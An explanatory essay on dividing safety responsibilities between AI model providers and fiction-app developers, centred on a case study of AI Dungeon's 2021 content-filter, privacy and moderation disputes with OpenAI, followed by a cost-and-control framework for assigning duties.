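# Dividing safety responsibility between AI model providers and the makers of fiction apps

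## Who is involved when an app generates a story

An AI fiction app lets a person write part of a story while a language model writes the rest. A language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some fiction apps work like a text adventure, some like a chat with an invented character, and others help the user write a manuscript. Many app makers don't train a model themselves, but send the user's words over the internet to a model that another company built and show the user its output.

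At least two companies help produce each paragraph of the story. If a paragraph breaks the law or hurts someone, one of them perhaps should have prevented, noticed or reported it, and one may have to pay. Contracts, published policies and the law settle some of these responsibilities, but others remain unsettled until something goes wrong.

Fiction accounts for a large share of the use of these models on at least one platform. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that passed through OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to hundreds of models. Roleplay, a label that covers interactive storytelling and character chat, made up about 52% of the traffic to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Models available only from their makers still handled about 42% of all roleplay traffic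 in late 2025, down from roughly 70% in May. The researchers work for OpenRouter and a venture capital firm, and software assigned the categories after reading at most the first 1,000 characters of about one prompt in 400. The roleplay label also includes adult content of every kind. The figures are good evidence that fiction is a major use of these models, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many people write it.

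### The parties

The model provider is the company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains a language model and offers it to others. The application developer is the company or person whose product sends users' text to a model and shows them the result. Latitude, which makes the adventure game AI Dungeon, is one example. The user writes and reads the story at the same time. There may also be later readers, who read the finished story but did not steer it.

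Developers often reach a provider's model through another company, such as a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines or an access intermediary like OpenRouter that forwards requests. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that nearly all AI products depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing, storage and networks, and that an app built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another. A developer who dislikes a provider's new content rule may therefore have to accept it for a while.

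App stores and payment companies do not handle the story turns, but they decide whether the app can reach customers and collect money. Google holds developers responsible for what generative apps in its Play store produce and requires those apps to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* make the developer answerable for everything in an app, including third-party components. So when a model writes something forbidden, the store complains to the developer, regardless of who trained the model.

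European law uses the word "provider" more broadly. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that the EU's AI Act also has a "downstream provider", which builds a model into its own system, including a model obtained from someone else by contract. A fiction app's developer can therefore be a provider under the Act even if it is only a customer of OpenAI.

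*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which Widder and Nafus found that engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, which can leave nobody responsible for harms elsewhere in a long supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies may withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, or may not know that they have created a risk. A risk may also arise only when two companies' work is combined. All of these problems can occur with a fiction app. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may bring out behaviour that the provider never saw in its own tests.

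### An invented example

The calculations below use a hypothetical app with 50,000 daily users, all adults, who each take 40 story turns a day, for a total of 2 million. A story turn is one exchange in which the user adds text and the model continues the story. The app uses a hosted model, which runs on computers belonging to the model's provider or a cloud company. Stories stay private unless users choose to put them in a public library. Only adults may hold an account, but this doesn't indicate what the stories contain.

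At that volume, a problem that occurs once in 100,000 turns occurs 20 times a day. If each turn took half a minute to read, reading them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software therefore has to do the first review and, for most turns, the only review.

### The path of a story turn

Suppose a user of the example app types that a smuggler slides a forged permit across the harbourmaster's desk. At this point only the user and the app have the sentence. The user also has considerable control over what follows. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that every prompt carries its author's values and intentions into the output, but that users, developers, institutions and societies share responsibility for that output. They focus more on factual questions than on fiction, but a story gives the user, if anything, more control.

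The app now assembles a request from the system prompt, the story so far and the new sentence, in that order. It has to resend the earlier text because the model keeps nothing between requests, which is why Microsoft describes the models it hosts as "stateless". Whoever receives the fortieth turn of a story therefore tends to receive much of the previous thirty-nine too. The developer can easily change the outcome at this step by setting a tone, ruling out a subject or stating that the user is an adult. The user usually cannot read these instructions, but the provider's machines receive them with the rest of the request.

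AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the app encrypts stored stories but sends the relevant parts to the model in readable form, because a model cannot work on encrypted text. An app can still hide the user's identity from the model provider. DuckDuckGo, which offers a chat service built on other companies' models, removes details such as the user's internet address, so every request appears to come from DuckDuckGo itself. A provider that receives a story this way can read it but cannot tell who is writing it, so if it objects, it can act against the app but not against the individual user. On Apple's devices, developers must also tell users and get their explicit permission before an app shares personal data with a third party's AI.

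An intermediary changes who sees the request. When a developer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs the filters and abuse checks, its authorised employees may review flagged text, and OpenAI receives none of it. OpenRouter passes the text on to the company running the model. By default, OpenRouter stores no prompts or replies except text it flags as possible child sexual abuse material and traffic to certain models that carry a retention requirement. Each company running a model applies its own retention policy, which the developer has to look up separately.

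Next the text reaches the model, which has been trained to decline or redirect some requests. This safety training took place before the story began and is the same for every customer. In a hosted model, only the provider can change it, but the developer can use the system prompt to counteract or reinforce its effects within limits the provider sets. No person reads the text at this stage. The model may write the bribery scene as asked, soften it, or stop and refuse.

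A filter is separate software that labels text as allowed or not, and the provider or cloud company may run one on the user's text, on the reply, or on both. Microsoft checks both while the request is in progress and can stop a reply before the app receives it. Abuse monitoring is slower. It looks for patterns over many requests, and its consequences fall on the developer's account. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists them in order of severity: an email, limits on use, a temporary suspension and, for serious violations, permanent closure. While a filter affects one reply, a suspension would stop the example app for all 50,000 users, most of whom had nothing to do with the cause.

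The developer then makes the final decision about what appears on the screen. AI Dungeon requests several candidate replies for each turn, so that if one fails the app's own filter, another can replace it. The player sees a message only when the app has nothing acceptable to show, which avoids many interruptions. It also means there are more texts to check than story turns.

After that, the turn may be stored in both the app's database and the provider's logs, under different rules. AI Dungeon's *What's the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* describes private stories, the default, as encrypted and inaccessible even to Latitude's staff, except when players give permission for support or send feedback with their current text. Latitude also calls private play unmoderated, meaning that players don't get warnings or bans for it, but the filter on the model's replies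 still runs.

Each provider sets how long it keeps its own copy of the text. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days for ordinary text sent by developers, but up to two years for text that its classifiers flag as a violation. Google keeps text for 55 days, and authorised employees may read what its systems flag. For the example app, 30 days of logs would hold 60 million story turns and 55 days would hold 110 million. A developer can promise that its own staff will never read a private story, but whether the provider's staff may read it depends on the contract.

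Some developers can arrange for the provider not to retain their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises approved customers that OpenAI staff cannot review their text, though the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its logs responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. Since June 2026, however, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* have required 30 days' retention for its most capable class of models on every platform. Humans can review the retained data only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag.

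Most stories are never published. If the author does publish, people who never chose the plot can read the story, and the developer's role becomes more like a librarian's. In AI Dungeon, anyone with the link can read an unlisted story, while a published one is open to everybody and falls under the community guidelines. Before a user can publish a scenario, which is a starting point for other people's stories, AI Dungeon has a model rate it as Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated. An author who disagrees with the rating can ask for a human review. The model provider may not know that any of this has happened, because it saw only a request and a reply, which look the same whether the story stays private or is published and becomes popular.

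### Five kinds of problem

Company rules tend to group different kinds of problems together. Google's examples of forbidden output for Play developers include malicious code, non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". Malicious code endangers strangers and a deepfake harms a particular person, but Google may object to a sexual app only because it does not want the app in its store. For generated fiction, it helps to separate five problems: text that is itself illegal, harm to a young or distressed reader, harm to a real person in the story, usable dangerous information, and lawful text that a company does not want.

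Some text may be illegal even if nobody other than the user has read it. The main category is sexual material about children, which companies treat as an exception to their ordinary privacy promises. OpenRouter, for example, screens for it even in the traffic of customers who have chosen zero retention. Countries differ on whether such laws cover purely written fiction, so the same private story could be lawful for a user in one country and an offence for a user in another, and nobody could tell which from the text alone.

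Whether a story harms a reader depends on who is reading. A suicide scene may be right for a novelist's book but wrong for a person in crisis to co-write. Telling these users apart requires knowing their age, their account history, or what they have written outside the story. The developer can have this information, but a provider that receives anonymous text can usually learn only what the story reveals. Limiting the example app to adults protects young readers only as far as the age check works, and it does not protect adults in distress.

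A real person who appears in a story is usually not a user of the app and may never learn of it. Apple forbids content likely to humiliate a targeted individual but generally exempts professional political satirists and humorists, which shows how hard it is to draw the line from the words alone. Software that can recognise a president's name still can't detect that a villain has the same name, street and limp as the user's neighbour. Much of the harm to the person depicted begins when the story is shared outside the author's account, so publication matters more here than for illegal text. That person also needs a way to complain without being a customer.

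Someone can use dangerous information from a story in real life if it is correct, even if a character says it. A thriller writer may want a chemist or hacker to sound expert, but readers seldom need the method to be correct. A small fiction company is unlikely to have the technical knowledge to judge whether a method would work, while the provider faces the same question from all its customers. Some misuse also becomes visible only across many requests, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retaining text from its strongest models.

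The remaining case is lawful text that hurts no one in particular but that some company refuses to carry. Any party can set such a limit, and the strictest one tends to bind the rest. Stripe, for example, turns down adult content even where it is legal to sell. In its *Prohibited and Restricted Businesses List*, the company cites requirements on payment processors, the demands of its financial partners and its own exposure to risk. In January 2024, Stripe extended its ban on adult services to AI-generated content that meets the same criteria, 404 Media reported.

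American officials have since pressed payment companies about turning customers away, though on narrower grounds. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about people who had lost access to services over their political or religious views. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* considered whether such moves might help adult games and found no guarantee that they would, because a proposed rule change on "reputation risk" would still leave financial firms free to make business decisions about their customers. A developer with lawful stories, adult readers and a willing model provider could still have to drop the stories to keep accepting card payments.

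## How the division of duties failed at AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was one of the first products to offer the public a large language model as a storyteller. In spring 2021, its developer, Latitude, and its model provider, OpenAI, had to stop the game from producing sexual content about children. Their methods harmed many players who had never written such content. The companies still give different accounts of how the episode began.

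### A game that came to depend on a supplier

Nick Walton, then a student in Utah, wrote the first version of AI Dungeon in 2019. It ran on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Walton shared the code for free, and 100,000 people played in the first week, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Walton then founded Latitude with a brother, Alan. At this stage the company did not need anyone's permission to run the game, because it had its own copy of the model and OpenAI did not receive the stories.

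That changed in mid-2020, when OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI hosted itself. Latitude launched a premium version called Dragon after several weeks of work with OpenAI, which included fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text) on data from AI Dungeon. Walton (2020) mentioned that, as a precaution, the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2 so that people could not use the game as a back door to OpenAI's service.

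The companies were less strict about what the stories contained. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. OpenAI also used the game in its marketing to show what its technology could do.

Within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton acknowledged that players had sent in examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. Over the following months, players posted publicly that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that screened out replies containing certain words, and it banned players when it learned they had generated sexual content about children. But in February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company would rather help players avoid content they disliked than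 restrict what they wrote.

### The complaint and the unannounced filter

OpenAI told Wired that it discovered the problem in April 2021 through a new monitoring system and asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude wrote two years later, in *OpenAI and Filters*, that it noticed such stories among those players had published and approached OpenAI itself. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude could see its public library and OpenAI could see the requests.

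Latitude says that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit the material, while Utah Business describes the stories as violating terms that OpenAI already had. This disagreement may not matter much, because Latitude agreed with the prohibition, and its April 2021 statement, quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, called the material a breach of Latitude's own policies. OpenAI and Latitude both wanted to keep these stories out but had no reliable way to do so.

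By Latitude's account, OpenAI let it choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed that OpenAI might shut the game down if it chose neither, and it built its own filter. The urgency came from material that may be illegal in itself, but OpenAI's filters would also have removed lawful stories about adults.

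Latitude switched the filter on as a test on April 26 without telling anyone. Some players saw only a message that the AI didn't know what to say, and began to speculate about censorship. Latitude explained the test the next day. The test covered sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who only appear to be minors.

The filter also blocked harmless text. Players reported warnings for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". One told Vice that in a story about a mother, the filter would not let the model mention her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but missed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first filter as a blocklist. A list of forbidden words is a poor tool for this job because it doesn't distinguish a child's age from a computer's.

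A false positive could also get a player banned, because Latitude's system issued bans automatically. The company later admitted that some of those bans were wrong. When the filter went live, players had no proper way to report a mistake; Walton told Vice that Latitude was still working on one.

The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Utah Business reported that the chat server of NovelAI, a new competitor using an open-weight model, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days. Three weeks after its first statement, Latitude had still not answered the players' complaints.

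### Who read the private stories

Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged. Reviewers were supposed to stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but might go on to the same player's other stories if it looked right. Walton said this happened in very few cases and that a Latitude developer did the reading. At the time, the company said it reviewed stories to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It later said that it had to review stories by hand to stay within OpenAI's rules.

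Many of the players who objected accepted that Latitude should police what people published, but not fiction that nobody else was meant to see. One player who had survived childhood sexual abuse told Vice that being able to pause and edit a scene made the game an excellent therapeutic tool, and compared the new policy to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

In the same week, players learned that outsiders could have read their stories too. Symmetrical Data Security's *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) is a security researcher's account of a flaw that exposed unpublished stories in bulk, at about 1,000 requests a minute. The researcher had reported the flaw once before, and Latitude had fixed it, but it came back. The researcher reported it again on April 19 and published the findings on April 28, after Latitude had fixed it.

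To show how serious the flaw was, the researcher collected all 343,000 adventures that players had created over four days, which contained 12 million actions. The researcher then removed multiplayer games, copied adventures, the model's own text and any adventures beyond five per player. That left 188,000 adventures and 3.9 million passages that players had typed. About 31% of the adventures contained words with only a sexual use, and about 46% contained some words unsuitable for work.

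The researcher called these percentages lower bounds because the word list was incomplete, but matching words can also mislabel innocent stories, as Latitude's filter had just done, so the true percentages could be lower. The count also doesn't show how many stories involved minors. It is good evidence, though, that a very large share of what Latitude's reviewers or a thief might read was private sexual writing. The staff could have checked very little of the text. Twelve million actions in four days is 3 million a day, so flagging even one in a thousand would have given Latitude's 20 employees 3,000 passages to read daily.

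Gizmodo Australia reported that Latitude notified its players nearly six months later. The researcher had obtained usernames along with the stories, but no passwords or email addresses. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* admits that the company took too long and says that, as far as the company knows, nobody else used the flaw.

A smaller leak came from OpenAI's side. On May 27, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI traced them to one contractor at Taskup, a company hired by OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. The contractor labelled text to help OpenAI get better at detecting sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission.

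The contractor also claimed to have information that would identify a player. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into the story, in which case removing the account name would not have made the text anonymous. Latitude again told its players late. It blames bad legal advice and a requirement at the time that OpenAI approve all its communications. This is only Latitude's account, and the company has an interest in sharing the blame, though it calls its own delay a mistake.

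### Text that the players did not write

Some of the offending text came from the model. Walton had fine-tuned the 2019 version on stories copied from ChooseYourStory.com, a site for interactive fiction. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019* recounts that some of the site's writers were upset to find their work in a public code repository and later noticed their characters' names in AI Dungeon.

In 2021, players found unsafe material in the game's fine-tuning data. Latitude removed it, trained a new model and acknowledged that it should have screened the data first. The company says it later found unsafe data in OpenAI's underlying model as well, which Latitude could not change. The game therefore kept producing prohibited text, and Latitude banned some players for it.

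A story app can easily mistake the model's words for the player's. Fine-tuning teaches a model to continue text in the manner of its examples, so a model trained on unsuitable examples is more likely to introduce the same themes unprompted. Because the app resends the story on every turn, a filter that does not track who wrote each sentence can flag the model's words as though the player had typed them.

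### What the August arrangement changed

By early May, OpenAI had begun requiring Latitude to use OpenAI's filter, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired. That filter also blocked stories that Latitude allowed, so the requirement brought back the problem Latitude had tried to avoid.

In mid-August, according to a Latitude announcement quoted by Techdirt, OpenAI and Latitude agreed to change what happened when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter. Instead of blocking the player, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models, which would continue the story under Latitude's narrower rules. A bloody sword fight could then go ahead on Latitude's model, but sexual content about minors remained forbidden on both companies' models. Latitude also ended manual review that month.

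This gave each side most of what it wanted. OpenAI's model no longer wrote the stories OpenAI objected to, and Latitude kept GPT-3 for everything else. Players got fewer interruptions and fewer mistaken suspensions.

But OpenAI's filter was no more accurate than before. It still had to examine the text and still flagged harmless passages, although a mistake now meant a slower reply from another model instead of a blocked story. Subscribers who had paid for Dragon did not get it on those turns. If a provider's filter flagged one turn in 200 at the example app with 2 million turns a day, another model would answer 10,000 turns a day.

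The arrangement also left Latitude alone with the riskiest requests, because OpenAI's filter picked out the text most likely to cause trouble and passed it to the smaller company. If Latitude's own filter then missed something illegal, the harm was the same even though OpenAI's model had not written it. This division was sensible for violence and sex between adults, where the companies differed only in what they wanted to allow, but it removed a second check on the material that had started the dispute.

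Rerouting was possible only because Latitude had other models to use. A later roadmap lists one that Latitude had fine-tuned from GPT-J, an open-weight model. The company eventually moved its main business away from OpenAI. AI21 Labs, a competing model provider that won the work, says in its own promotional material that OpenAI was not aligned with Latitude's vision. Latitude says its system no longer depends on any single provider.

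### The rules and models now

Latitude no longer moderates private single-player stories. Instead, it restricts the model, which it calls the "Walls Approach". The only limit AI Dungeon sets for everybody is that the model must not produce content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.

Players can set stricter limits for themselves. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes three levels, Safe (the default), Moderate and Mature, and players must confirm that they are at least 18 to choose Mature. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* explains that the game sends the model's replies to Hive, an outside company whose software scores them for safety. Latitude says that Hive deletes the text immediately and that nobody there looks at it.

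Latitude's statements about human review appear to conflict. The moderation rules say that humans never review cases in which the model reaches its boundaries. The page on safety settings says that a player who thinks the filter has made a mistake can press a button to carry on, which sends the story anonymously for review. These statements are compatible if software does the reviewing, or if Latitude counts pressing the button as permission. Either way, a player whom the filter wrongly stops has to submit the story to continue it there. The Taskup leak showed that a story without an account name attached can still contain a real person's name.

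Many more rules apply to published content. Latitude's *Community Guidelines* allow explicit sex between consenting adults under the Unrated label, but ban sexual content involving minors, sexual violence, hateful content and harmful content about real people, among other things. A disclaimer that every character is an adult does not make sexual content acceptable if the setting, such as a high school, implies otherwise.

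The penalties mostly concern publishing. Latitude can remove a cover image or comment, change a story's rating and lock it, refuse publication, or restrict a user's ability to publish. It reserves a total ban for especially serious or frequent violations and for attempts to get around a restriction. Users can dispute a decision by email and petition to have a restriction lifted.

AI Dungeon's models have changed completely since 2021. Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* lists DeepSeek models, the GLM family, Google's Gemma, and Nous Research's Hermes 3, along with Latitude's own fine-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. These are open-weight models, so when another company runs them, their makers cannot monitor the stories or impose a new filter. OpenAI's monitoring caused Latitude a lot of trouble, but by OpenAI's account it also found the prohibited stories. With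 these models, Latitude has to find such stories itself or pay someone else to do it.

### Who could have prevented each failure

The party that could have prevented a failure was often not the one that paid for it.

| Failure | Who could have prevented it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: no effective limit before April 2021 | OpenAI, by not waiving its filters without a substitute; Latitude, by enforcing its own policy | Both companies, then players caught by the hurried remedy |
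| Training data: unsafe text in the models | Latitude for the fine-tuning data; OpenAI for the underlying model | Players, including some whom Latitude banned for the model's words |
| Filter: too many false positives | Latitude, which built it; OpenAI, which set the deadline | Players first, then Latitude in lost subscribers |
| Notice: late or missing announcements | Latitude; OpenAI in part for the Taskup leak | Players, and Latitude's reputation |
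| Privacy: staff review and two leaks | Latitude for its security flaw; OpenAI for its labelling vendor; both for staff review | Players |
| Appeal: bans with no reliable way to correct them | Latitude | Players with wrongful bans |

OpenAI's central demand is hard to fault. Its own computers were generating sexual stories about children, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that this was not one of the difficult moderation decisions. OpenAI's earlier decision to waive its filters for a game whose main attraction was that players could write anything is harder to defend. It then gave the developer very little time to replace the filters, and the remedy it offered would have removed a good deal of lawful fiction along with the sexual content about children.

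Latitude controlled neither the deadline nor the underlying model. The short deadline explains the crude filter, but not why the company said nothing to its players, since a notice would have taken an hour to write. It also isn't clear that Latitude needed to ban anyone based on an untested filter. Blocking the reply would have kept the text off the screen, and a player affected by a false positive would have lost only one turn of a story. The game works roughly this way now, but Latitude maintains that OpenAI's policy required the bans, so it may not have had this option in 2021.

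Some players had deliberately produced the prohibited stories, and they have little to complain of. Many others supported the ban but objected to having their private fiction read. One wrote on the game's chat server that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that enforcement would gradually spread to other content. That fear was partly justified, because by August OpenAI's filter was blocking stories that Latitude's own policies allowed.

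The wrongful bans were probably the easiest failure to avoid. The security researcher separated the players' text from the model's, so Latitude must have recorded which was which. A reviewer could have checked who wrote the offending sentence before closing an account. This would not have settled every case, since players can edit the model's text, but it would have caught the most obvious mistakes. OpenAI would have found this harder, because a provider receives the story as one assembled request and may not be able to tell the player's text from the model's.

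## Assigning each safety duty to a party

Several of AI Dungeon's failures involved safety duties that were held by the wrong company or that neither company had clearly taken on. A developer can look for such duties before launching a new app, and an outsider can look for them in an existing arrangement. Either can list the duties separately, ask five questions about each, and then name the company that leads, the company that supports it, and the evidence that would show they did the work.

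### Listing the duties

"Safety" is too broad a duty to assign to anyone. The political theorist Dennis Thompson makes a similar point about public disasters in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). If investigators describe an outcome as the environmental harm from an oil spill, they may find no individual who caused it. They are more likely to find one if they describe it as a failure to take the usual precautions while drilling.

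For a fiction app, "protect children" likewise covers several duties: keeping under-18s from opening accounts, stopping the model from writing sexual content about children, and reporting such content if it appears. The same company may not be the best choice for all three. The list should also include dull duties, such as answering appeals or telling the other company about a new model version, because nobody is likely to volunteer for them.

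### Five questions about each duty

Assigning a safety duty starts with asking who can control the outcome. Only the provider can change a hosted model's training, and only the app developer can decide who may open an account. Both parties influence some outcomes, such as whether the model refuses a request.

The company with control may lack the knowledge it needs, in which case the other company has to supply it. The provider sees patterns across many apps and has test results that it may not publish. The developer knows how old an account is, what its owner has complained about and whether a private story later became public.

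The question of who can act most cheaply comes from the economics of accident law. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the idea in an encyclopedia article on liability rules. If either of two parties could prevent an accident and they could bargain beforehand at no cost, they would agree that the one with the cheaper precaution should take it. Strangers usually can't bargain beforehand, so the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that courts should place the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident at the least cost, even if that was the victim or a third party.

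A provider and a developer can negotiate their contract, but the app's readers and the real people depicted in its stories, such as a neighbour cast as a villain, have no part in that negotiation. The two companies may therefore agree to terms that suit them but harm others.

Calabresi's rule also applies only when one party's precaution is enough. Schäfer and Schönenberger give separate treatment to accidents that require care from both sides, and many of a fiction app's duties require care from both sides too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exposes only some of them to loss encourages the others to invest too little in prevention.

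Specifying what each company must do is better than declaring that they share responsibility. If the companies split every loss in half, a company may have no financial reason to take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $10 and prevents $15 of harm. A company that bears half the loss would save only $7.50 by taking it.

The next consideration is which company gains when a safety duty is neglected. A developer that sells subscriptions earns money from a fifteen-year-old who passes as an adult, and from a lonely user who plays all night. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated talking toys an unacceptable risk, partly because their design features create emotional attachment. The model provider also gains from this use if it charges by the amount of text. The company that gains is often the only one able to act, so moving the duty to another party may not help. In that case,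 another party should see evidence of whether the company is meeting the duty.

The last question is who may legitimately decide what fiction adults read. A provider should not suppress a theme merely because it can do so across hundreds of apps at less expense than any single app could. Legislatures have made the decision for illegal material. For lawful fiction, adult readers have the best claim to choose what they read, and a developer can fairly choose what kind of fiction to offer because a dissatisfied reader can try another app.

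A provider may also refuse to let its model write something, just as a publisher may turn down a book. But if a few providers supply most apps, their refusals begin to work like a general rule. That is a good reason for a provider to set few rules that developers and users can't switch off, and to publish those rules before developers build on the model.

The five answers will sometimes conflict. A company that lacks the control or legitimacy to carry out a duty should be ruled out. The choice of which remaining company leads can then depend on knowledge and cost. A company likely to neglect the duty should not be left to check its own work.

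### A shared filter and a separate age check

In a hypothetical example, 500 apps use the same provider, and all of them need a filter that blocks sexual content about children. A shared filter costs the provider $3 million a year to build and maintain, and each app spends $10,000 to connect to it and test it. An app that builds its own filter spends $200,000 a year.

Suppose the example app pays an age-checking service 50 cents for each of its 50,000 users and spends $15,000 connecting to it. If the model provider runs the check instead, each check costs the same, but linking the app's accounts to the provider's identity system costs $40,000. Users also have to identify themselves to a company they may never have heard of. If 5% of them leave, and each was worth $30 a year, the app loses another $75,000 a year.

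| Duty | Yearly cost per app if the provider does it | Yearly cost per app if the developer does it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sexual content about children | $16,000 | $200,000 |
| Age check | $140,000 | $40,000 |

The shared filter is cheaper once at least 16 apps use it. The age check would still cost less if the developer ran it, even if no users quit, because the provider's version would cost $65,000. The provider's version would also reveal to the provider who is writing each story, which some apps conceal. An app store that already knew a customer's age might check it for less than either company, and Calabresi's rule allows for such a third party.

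These savings depend on app makers needing to block the same content. Every app has to keep out sexual content about children, so one filter can serve all of them. But app makers will disagree about whether to allow bloody sword fights, and at AI Dungeon a provider's filter that also blocked violence was not worth using, however little it cost.

### Are developers "best positioned"?

Providers have their own view of who should lead. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells developers that they are "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment" because they control their product's design, user base and content flows. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

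1. Some risks come from a particular product and not from the model in general.
2. The developer controls the product's design, who uses it and how content moves through it.
3. Whoever controls those things can reduce the product's particular risks better than anyone else.
4. Whoever can best reduce a risk should be responsible for reducing it.
5. The developer should therefore be responsible for the particular risks of its product.

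The claim about control is mostly true. The example app's developer decided to admit only adults, wrote the system prompt and opened a public library, and the provider could have done none of this. But a developer may control a product without having the tools or knowledge to make it safer. Making the best-placed party responsible also doesn't excuse everyone else, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The company says it trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, monitors its services, and reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States.

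However, the argument does not justify every duty that Anthropic attaches to it. The guidance makes developers responsible, whatever their platform's size, for safeguards against users who try to elicit sexual content about minors, including in fiction. But users could try this on any app with any model, so the risk is not specific to one deployment and the argument gives no reason for the developer to lead on it. A second check by the developer may still be sensible.

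Developers can make three replies. The first is that many of them are too small to build safeguards. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. They note that those who adapt models range from individuals to multinationals, and that regulation tends to burden the smallest most.

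A developer working alone on a fiction app can't train a classifier, but can switch on the provider's filter or buy one. Anthropic also refers developers to Pathways, a free programme from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, with templates for starting a child-safety system. Some of the tools Anthropic lists suit fiction badly. Hash-matching, for instance, compares files with known abuse material, so it can't recognise a newly written story. Small size is therefore a good reason for the provider to build the filter, but it doesn't excuse an app with 50,000 daily users from checking ages.

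The second reply is that developers cannot inspect the model. Williams and colleagues accept that limited access can stop developers from finding risks, and that developers may unknowingly weaken a model's safeguards. A developer can still find common failures by testing what the model writes under the app's system prompt. However, to be about 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 turns, a tester needs roughly 300,000 turns without one. The example app produces that many in under four hours, but a developer who has not launched has no such traffic, and any developer still needs a way to recognise failures. The provider is better placed to find rare failures because it can pool evidence from all its customers.

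*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how hard it is to separate two duties when companies reuse models. The maker of a component should state the limits of its proper use, and whoever builds it into a product should check that it suits the purpose. A maker that leaves the intended use vague may be partly to blame. For a fiction app, a provider that has tested its model only on short questions should tell developers so, and a developer who plans forty-turn stories should test the model at that length.

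Finally, the developer can reply that it did not choose the model's training. This seems right, since Germani and Spitale point out that no prompt can fully make up for biased or incomplete training data, and Latitude could not remove the unsafe data it found in OpenAI's model. But the developer did choose the model and may be able to replace it, so it has some responsibility for choosing carefully. The provider should remain responsible for the training itself.

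Expert opinion tends to agree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median respondent held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 risks, and held users at most moderately responsible for any of them. The survey covered broad categories of risk, so it is better evidence about responsibility for training than about responsibility for checking a reader's age.

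Developers can pass duties down in the same way. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) criticises usage policies for giving users obligations they cannot meet. It may be fair to hold someone responsible for generating self-harm content to spread it, but relying on the same rule makes little sense when a person in crisis is asking the model for help.

### What Williams and colleagues recommend

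Williams and colleagues ask how governments, mainly in the EU and Britain, should treat companies that adapt someone else's model. They exclude companies that use a model as it is, but count prompting as a modification. A fiction app with a long system prompt falls somewhere near the boundary between using a model as it is and modifying it.

They compare three approaches. Governments could directly regulate the companies that adapt models, which would let a regulator intervene against a risky change but would bring thousands of small firms under the rules. Governments could instead require model providers to guard against risky adaptations. That would keep the number of regulated companies small, but providers can't predict every adaptation and might forbid too many. It might also encourage them to store chat logs for long periods, which would worry people who write private fiction. The third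 approach is to add no regulation and rely on voluntary guidance or a clearer account of existing liability law. This is the lightest option, but it may not give companies enough reason to act.

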